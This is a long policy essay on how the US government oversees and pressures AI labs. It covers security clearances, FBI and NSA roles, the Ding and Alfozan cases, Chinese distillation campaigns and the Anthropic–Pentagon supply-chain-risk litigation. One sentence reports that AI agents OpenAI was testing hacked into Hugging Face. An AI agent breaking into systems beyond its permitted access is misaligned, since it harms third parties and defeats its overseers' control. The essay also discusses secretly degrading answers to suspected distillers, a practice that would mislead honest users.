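A reasonable estimate of the limit for a real lab is therefore about half of the core researchers. It would be lower if more of them were foreign or if few could do one another's jobs. If only four engineers know how to run the largest training jobs and all four need clearances, officials could stop the next model by suspending their clearances. Fernhill could reduce that risk by teaching uncleared colleagues to do the work, if the government allowed it.

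A clearance requirement would change whom Fernhill hired even if officials rejected few candidates. The citizenship rule would exclude 120 people before anyone looked at their files. At the 98 percent success rate that a Pentagon official reported for clearance cases, officials would reject about four of the 180 citizens. Many researchers would also take a job elsewhere rather than wait for a clearance. At the recent average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, someone who applied on 1 January would be cleared around 1 September.

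Some researchers would object to a clearance requirement on principle. Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon contract. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research there, left for Anthropic around the same time and praised its values, though he also wanted to return to hands-on research. These are only two departures, but neither person had to accept new limits on their own travel or foreign contacts. A clearance requirement for all core researchers would probably drive out more people.

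Suppose instead that Fernhill puts 160 cleared people, the same 8 percent of the company, in a separate public-sector team that installs and supports its government version. If officials suspended all their clearances, Fernhill would lose its classified business and might have to dismiss some of the team. But the researchers would still train the next public model, and Fernhill could still hire anyone it liked to help them.

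The separation works only if it holds in practice. If the team regularly borrows researchers to fix problems on classified networks, those researchers will need clearances too, and managers may start to prefer candidates who can get them. OpenAI's promise of cleared safety and alignment researchers already makes an exception to the separation, probably for a good reason, since people who understand the models are better at noticing misuse. The exception gives the government little power over hiring as long as few researchers are cleared and their uncleared colleagues can do the same work on the public models. The government would gain more power if OpenAI required a clearance to join the safety team.

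## FBI and intelligence agencies in lab security

Besides vetting, the FBI and the intelligence agencies warn labs about spies, test their defenses and investigate thefts. The government's power over a lab depends on whether it is helping the lab, investigating a crime or supervising the lab's security, though officials tend to call all of this "partnership."

### Help, investigation and supervision

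Agencies help labs mostly by sharing information. When an agency learns that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a lab, officials first have to decide how much they can reveal without exposing their source. They may then tell the lab's security team which accounts or techniques to look for. They can tell a security officer with a clearance more of the reasons, which is one practical benefit of having cleared staff. Government hackers can also attack a lab's systems with its permission and report the weaknesses they find. A lab can refuse all of this help, and no official can fine it for doing so, though its executives might struggle to explain the refusal after a theft.

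No general law requires a company to report stolen trade secrets, so a lab that discovers a theft can usually decide whether to call the FBI. It has less choice after that, because prosecutors choose the charges and can subpoena documents and testimony even if the lab would rather drop the matter.

A lab can also be the subject of an investigation, so one that shares its logs as a victim has to consider what else investigators might find in them. OpenAI had reason to think about both roles in 2026. That summer, agents it was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and The Indian Express reports that state, local and federal officials, including the White House, looked into the incident. A few months later, OpenAI asked the FBI to investigate a recorder hidden in its conference room.

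DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, supervises contractors with a facility clearance, which means it has standing power to require security measures and check that contractors have taken them. It can inspect the rooms and computers they use for classified work, and a contractor that refuses its requirements must give up its clearance or risk losing it. The FBI and the NSA have no comparable general power over how a lab protects its commercial models. Neither does the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks.

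### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence summarized in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would have helped someone build the machines that train a model but didn't contain a finished model.

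While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he circulated a company document with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used Ding's ID card to make it look as though he was at the office.

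Accounts of how much Ding took vary widely. Prosecutors described more than 500 files in one account and more than 1,000 in a later indictment, and the trial evidence covered over 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a Reuters count of about 14,000 pages, of which 105, less than 1 percent, held trade secrets. By that count, the number of pages taken is a poor guide to the damage. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see most of the documents, but the jury rejected that defense.

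On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade-secret theft. Both crimes involve taking a trade secret, but for economic espionage prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft. The Justice Department called the verdict the country's first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

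On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The order concerned Ding's state of mind during the uploads. His application to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai was weak evidence of that, because he applied only in late 2023, months after the last upload.

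The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions don't require a jury verdict, so officials could act against Ding's Chinese connections even after the espionage case had failed.

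### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and connected it to the television's USB port. OpenAI identified the employee it believed was responsible and referred the matter to the FBI. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

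Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November and could receive up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. To convict him, prosecutors don't have to prove that he worked for a foreign state or that the recordings contained trade secrets.

The suspicion that Alfozan was spying comes mainly from his Saudi contacts. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in the kingdom. They also claim he used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and HUMAIN, a state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. When the Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond, Magistrate Judge Alex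 Tse asked, "Is he risking anything?", and denied bail on 19 October, Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to become a citizen. They called him an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. They also said that suspicious electronics from his home monitored things like heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

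In November prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on Alfozan's laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. But they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may have such material for his job.

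The next day prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on the request was due on 3 December.

| Defendant | Charge | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ding | Economic espionage, seven counts | Jury convicted him in January; judge overturned the convictions in August |
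| Ding | Trade-secret theft, seven counts | Convictions stand; sentenced to a year less one day; appealing |
| Alfozan | Intercepting oral communications, one count | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek to revoke his bail; trial set for 20 January 2027, though the defense wants a delay |

Senior officials presented the Alfozan case as a matter of national security from the start. FBI Director Kash Patel said that protecting AI secrets was "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that the case showed how far people would go to supplant or keep up with American leadership in AI. Five weeks after the charge became public, prosecutors told the court that they had no evidence of espionage, though they may still find some. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes an October filing by prosecutors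 saying the investigation "may result in additional serious charges".

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. That limits the likely damage, though a recording of executives discussing research or a negotiation could still help a competitor.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A foreign company can copy some of what a lab's model can do through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This requires neither a spy inside the lab nor access to the stronger model's weights.

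On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA issued a joint advisory, which the NSA published as *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words) across millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company targeted.

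The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they also wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The published volume isn't enough to tell whether this is true. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens would be a small part of the total. But answers from a strong model are most useful in the later stages of training, when the quality of examples matters more than the quantity.

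Much of what the public knows came first from the labs. In February, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges across over 24,000 fake accounts. The agencies later named the same three companies and three others. They may have added their own secret intelligence, particularly about the Chinese government, but outsiders can't tell how much of the advisory independently confirms the labs' complaints rather than repeating them.

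Anthropic's numbers also show why one lab has trouble detecting the practice:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could reach 670 exchanges in a few weeks, so each account might look normal. The pattern appears only when someone compares many accounts, and a developer can spread its questions across several labs and cloud companies. ExecutiveGov reports that the Chinese companies allegedly bought access through a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" and obtained premium subscriptions in bulk.

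The agencies recommended that the labs watch for suspicious accounts and share what they find with each other and with cloud operators. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. These recommendations are voluntary. A lab that follows the last one and suspects the wrong customer will deliberately give an honest user worse answers without telling them. Some distillers are academics, and Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that most people see academic distillation as legitimate if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

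The Chinese embassy had called similar accusations "pure slander" in April, PC Gamer reports. It was replying to an earlier White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted by ASIS International). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's planned visit to Beijing.

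The White House also promised in April to share information with American labs and help them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs. The advisory is still useful because the labs are competitors and cannot see each other's traffic. It is also unusually easy to evaluate because the agencies published it.

### How well the labs protect themselves

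OpenAI's executives and board began hearing internal complaints about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for an article in The Indian Express. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

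The specific complaints were fairly ordinary. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single large repository, and much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat program. Three people said it hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some intruders, but an AI agent can now search that much material quickly.

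In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, later showed some board members a memo about how easily China could infiltrate the company, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The title was meant to provoke, and neither it nor the break-in establishes that China had infiltrated OpenAI.

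OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, that the main repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August, according to one of the people, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, which suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously and thought it had a lot to fix.

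Outsiders also had some success breaking into labs in 2026. Hacktron AI, a security company, said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They reached some internal systems, including the main repository. In late October another startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records, which leaves open how much technical information the intruders saw.

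The labs also train their staff to expect spies. In one OpenAI scenario, a stranger regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground and gradually asks another parent about their work. Mint reports that OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transit and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaning staff are compromised. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders. These precautions take little effort, but they would not have stopped Ding or the person who hid the recorder, since both had legitimate access to a company's offices or files.

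### How much the state can do

The FBI would do much of the work of finding foreign spies around a lab, but its ability to do so is disputed. Five people told NPR for *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices have filled only 50 to 60 percent of their positions. Several offices have halved their number of squads.

None of the people described an order to cut counterintelligence. The FBI's leaders wanted more work on violent crime and immigration, so field offices moved agents and analysts to those areas and left their old positions empty. The bureau has also lost more than 1,500 special agents since January 2025, a net loss of about 650 after hiring. The lost experience is harder to replace than the headcount, because agents can spend years building sources. Patel's leadership also dismissed five agents and a supervisor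 who worked on Iranian threats, days before the war with Iran began.

An FBI spokesperson called the account false and said the bureau "maintains a robust counterintelligence operation". The spokesperson cited task forces of more than 1,500 people, but that total includes staff from other agencies and from state and local police. The FBI could have both large task forces and half-empty squads, so the figure doesn't refute NPR's. Patel has also told Congress that under his leadership the FBI has arrested more spies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea than ever before, but NPR couldn't verify this. Arrests are a limited measure because a successful operation may end with a diplomat quietly leaving the country.

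Constant surveillance shows how quickly a shortage could matter. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping two people on a suspect at all times takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each:

168 × 2 ÷ 40 = 8.4

A squad with 12 positions would have six or seven people at 50 to 60 percent strength, too few to watch one suspect without help. The FBI's specialist surveillance teams could do some of the watching, but the squad would still need analysts to interpret what the teams saw. NPR's sources said the loss of analysts had made it harder to start new cases.

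The Disruptive Technology Strike Force has reportedly ended as well. The Justice and Commerce Departments created it in 2023 to bring prosecutors, FBI agents and export investigators together on cases of technology theft and smuggling, and used it to coordinate the charges against Ding. Those officials can still cooperate without it, so its end would do the most harm if nobody else now has the job of bringing them together.

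The NSA's AI Security Center, also created in 2023, has a role in the security partnerships that the White House offered labs in NSPM-11. The NSA set it up under Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board. The center offers companies intelligence and technical knowledge that few of them could get elsewhere, but it doesn't follow suspects or build criminal cases as the FBI does. The NSA is not known to publish the center's staffing, so it is unclear whether the center could help several labs at once.

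In October, President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee AI policy and put Clayton in charge of it. The force first met on 15 October. Frudd reported in The Epoch Times that it outlined a plan to carry out the voluntary accord that technology executives had signed in September. It also asked the president's science advisers for a study of risks, created committees and arranged regular reports on how AI affects jobs. None of these steps adds counterintelligence agents, and Clayton's appointment matters more for the labs' independence because he coordinates the intelligence agencies and now also leads the White House's work on AI policy.

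The partnerships under NSPM-11 were due by 3 October, but neither the agencies nor the labs appear to have announced one by early December. The September advisory serves one of the memorandum's aims, stopping distillation, but the White House had promised that kind of help in April, before the memorandum existed. Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have made confidential agreements. One drawback of doing this work in secret is that outsiders can't tell which.

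### Protection that outsiders cannot check

A lab can improve its locks and software, but it can't read a foreign intelligence service's messages or arrest its officers. DePue's complaint about speed also supports Aschenbrenner's argument that competition discourages labs from accepting security measures that slow their research. Both are good reasons for the state to do more for AI labs than it does for ordinary software companies.

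The known cases support state protection less than they first appear to. Ding copied files to a personal account over nearly a year. A routine check found the recorder at OpenAI, according to Antena 3. Hacktron and Cathedral were small companies, and Hacktron's researchers used a commercial model. Better monitoring and tighter access controls at the companies themselves might have prevented or shortened most of these incidents. But the known cases are a biased sample, since the most skilled spies are the least likely to get caught. Randy Watt, who has a commercial interest because his firm sells security assessments, told The Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Nobody has the data to confirm or refute his claim.

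Government help can turn into supervision without any change in the law, which threatens a lab's independence. Suppose the NSA tests the defenses of Fernhill, the fictional lab from earlier sections, and recommends 12 improvements. Fernhill makes 11 of them but declines to install a sensor that would send records of its network traffic to the agency, because the records would reveal what its customers do. The NSA is still only helping if it keeps sending warnings as before. But if the warnings stop, or a Pentagon contracting officer starts asking about the missing sensor, Fernhill will probably install it.

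Nobody outside would notice the difference, because the recommendation, the refusal and the warnings would all be secret. Most of Fernhill's directors might not have the clearance to learn all the details. The lab's employees and customers would know only that it works with the government on security.

Open courts have provided the best public check on the government's claims so far. A judge decided that prosecutors hadn't proved Ding was helping the Chinese state. Senior officials presented Alfozan's case as part of a struggle between nations, but prosecutors later had to tell a judge that they lacked evidence of espionage. If an intelligence official had made the same claims to a lab in a private briefing, the lab might have fired or avoided hiring people because of them, without anyone having to show a judge the evidence.

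The congressional intelligence committees can question the agencies about their secret help to labs, and inspectors general can investigate the agencies. But both rely heavily on what the agencies record and disclose, and they have little reason to look at a case unless somebody complains, which a researcher can't do if she doesn't know that an agency warned her employer about her.

A shortage of counterintelligence staff could make partnerships with the agencies a worse deal for the labs. Sending a lab a list of requirements and inspecting the results takes far fewer people than following foreign intelligence officers around San Francisco. An understaffed government might therefore gain access to a lab's systems and staff records without being able to stop many spies. A lab considering a partnership should ask what the agencies want to see, what they will do for the lab, and how many people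 they will assign to it.

Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. Technology companies already publish approximate counts of the national security demands they receive for users' data. A lab could also report which agencies work with it, what kinds of records they can see, and how many of their recommendations it has accepted and declined. A foreign service would learn little from this about particular weaknesses. The counts wouldn't show whether a declined recommendation was important or what happened afterwards, so an inspector general would still need to review a sample of cases and speak to the lab without the agency present.

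## What it costs a lab to refuse

A lab considering refusing an official request has to guess how the government would respond. Some evidence comes from early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic then sued, and the government had to hand over more than 1,500 pages of records, so the dispute is much better documented than most ties between labs and the state.

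### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

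The policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce the two limits. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't protect Americans enough. On weapons, he wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough,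 given what a mistake could do. A more reliable model might resolve his objection about weapons but not the one about surveillance.

Compromise became harder in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken his own rule. The dispute also became public as Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported both sides' positions.

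Michael claims Anthropic wanted more than two clauses. In a sworn declaration, he said its leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, it explains much of the Pentagon's alarm, because the military would not want to have to call a supplier during an attack.

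### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to supply what it needs for national defense.

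The two threats are easier to reconcile than Lin suggests. She thought they contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it, but an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the customer depends on it. If either threat were carried out, Anthropic would lose much more than the contract by refusing.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out.

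About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The order could have threatened the company's survival. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists Google and AWS as the only public companies that own 10 percent or more of it. Both do business with the Pentagon, and AWS also supplies Anthropic with computing power. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military.

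Within days, the Treasury and the State Department moved to drop Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. But the Pentagon was still negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes with the same label

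Hegseth's formal designations were narrower than his social media post. He made two, each under a different statute that uses the term "supply chain risk".

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A 2010 law to protect military systems from attack | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
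| What the designation barred | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| What it left open | Other agencies' purchases and contractors' unrelated business | Other agencies' purchases and contractors' unrelated business |
| Where Anthropic sued | The federal court in San Francisco | The appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), the only court that can review it |
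| Status in late November 2026 | Struck down in August | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Both laws require an official to find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Under section 4713, the company normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion takes effect. Hegseth skipped that step by declaring the matter urgent.

Even the narrower ban can affect more than direct military work. The contract clause that implements section 4713 forbids contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports military work. Contractors also have to answer requests to certify that they don't use the product, and some may find it simpler to drop Claude entirely.

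### The California case

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The government appealed in April, but both sides later agreed to pause the appeal and wait for the Washington court.

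On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On free speech, she had to decide whether officials acted because of what Anthropic said publicly or because it refused a contract term. She relied partly on Michael's four-page memo justifying the section 3252 designation. He wrote that the company's risk level had risen during the negotiations, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

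The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this. The two limits had been in force for about two years without any official calling them a security risk. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. If so, a deal wouldn't have removed the risk, which makes it hard to explain why Michael was still trying to reach one.

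She also found that officials should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access or change a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government didn't dispute this evidence and stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, so a conversation beforehand might have cleared up the mistake.

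Lin held that an "adversary" under section 3252 doesn't include a supplier that openly enforces its terms of use, and that the section gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. The company lost its argument that the president had violated the separation of powers, along with some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

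### The Washington case

In Washington, Anthropic first asked the court to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. Three judges refused on 8 April. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that they accepted Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly.

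On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and in the majority's view this is enough to create a risk that it would deny the Pentagon a function.

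Anthropic also argued that it can't reach a model after delivering it. The majority replied that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever, and that Anthropic decides how to train the next one. The judges thought Hegseth could cut ties completely instead of taking less intrusive measures, and that he didn't have to examine every contractor's use of Claude first.

They were less convincing in holding that the missing notice did no harm because Anthropic made its case afterwards and Hegseth rejected it in June. Hegseth had written on 27 February, before he made any formal finding, that his decision was final. His refusal to change his mind in June doesn't establish that he would have rejected Anthropic's case at the start.

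On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Officials had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay. Katsas's finding conflicts with Lin's about motive, though the two courts were judging different actions. Both could be largely right if the refusal led to the exclusion and the public criticism explains why officials went so much further. On Lin's account, a quiet refusal might have brought a milder response, while on the majority's reading, another lab that refused quietly could face the same exclusion.

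Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and argued that Congress meant similarly deceptive acts. In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

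Her concern applies to much more than AI. National Law Review points out that a software company can usually cut off a customer that doesn't pay, and that under the majority's reading this ordinary feature could make the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,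 2026).

The two sides showed no sign of settling. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies may buy it.

### The best case for each side

The government's best argument is that a commander who plans around a tool needs to know it will work, and every new version of Claude depends on decisions Anthropic makes in training. This argument holds even if Anthropic isn't hostile. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of an essential tool reserving control over lawful military uses. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think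 tank close to the administration, and filed a brief on the government's side.

This argument also explains why ending Anthropic's own contract might not have been enough. Claude had reached the military largely through Palantir and other contractors, so if the Pentagon had stopped buying directly from Anthropic, the model and its limits could have stayed in other companies' products.

Anthropic never claimed a right to military business. Its lawyers wrote that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, negotiate their terms and manage their subcontractors through ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon could have cancelled Anthropic's contract, bought from OpenAI and told Palantir to use another model for military work. On this view, those steps could have solved its problem without a national security label designed for saboteurs.

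That seems to be the better argument about the designations, though not about the Pentagon's right to replace Claude. Someone planning to sabotage a model would probably accept the "all lawful uses" clause and say nothing. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it objected to, so officials could test Claude for unwanted refusals and plan around them. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings outsiders can't fully inspect. That left the government relying on its distrust of Anthropic, which doesn't explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude or why contractors had to end unrelated business with the company.

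The Pentagon did not insist on a supplier with no limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, and its published clause on weapons adds little to existing law and policy. The Pentagon could therefore view the limits as set by law rather than by OpenAI. OpenAI also kept discretion over its filters. Under the majority's broad reading of "manipulate", a future secretary could cite that discretion as grounds to designate OpenAI too.

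### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full ban could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that means only $2 billion, it is 20 times the average yearly value of its Pentagon contract at the contract's ceiling, and about a tenth of revenue at the rate of early 2026:

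$2 billion ÷ $100 million = 20

$2 billion ÷ $19.2 billion ≈ 10 percent

This is a large loss for a company that gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government agencies. However, Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because courts grant emergency relief only to prevent serious harm. The estimate also assumed that the whole ban would stay in force. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's stronger claim that the blacklisting has already cost it billions. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own figure, not a court award.

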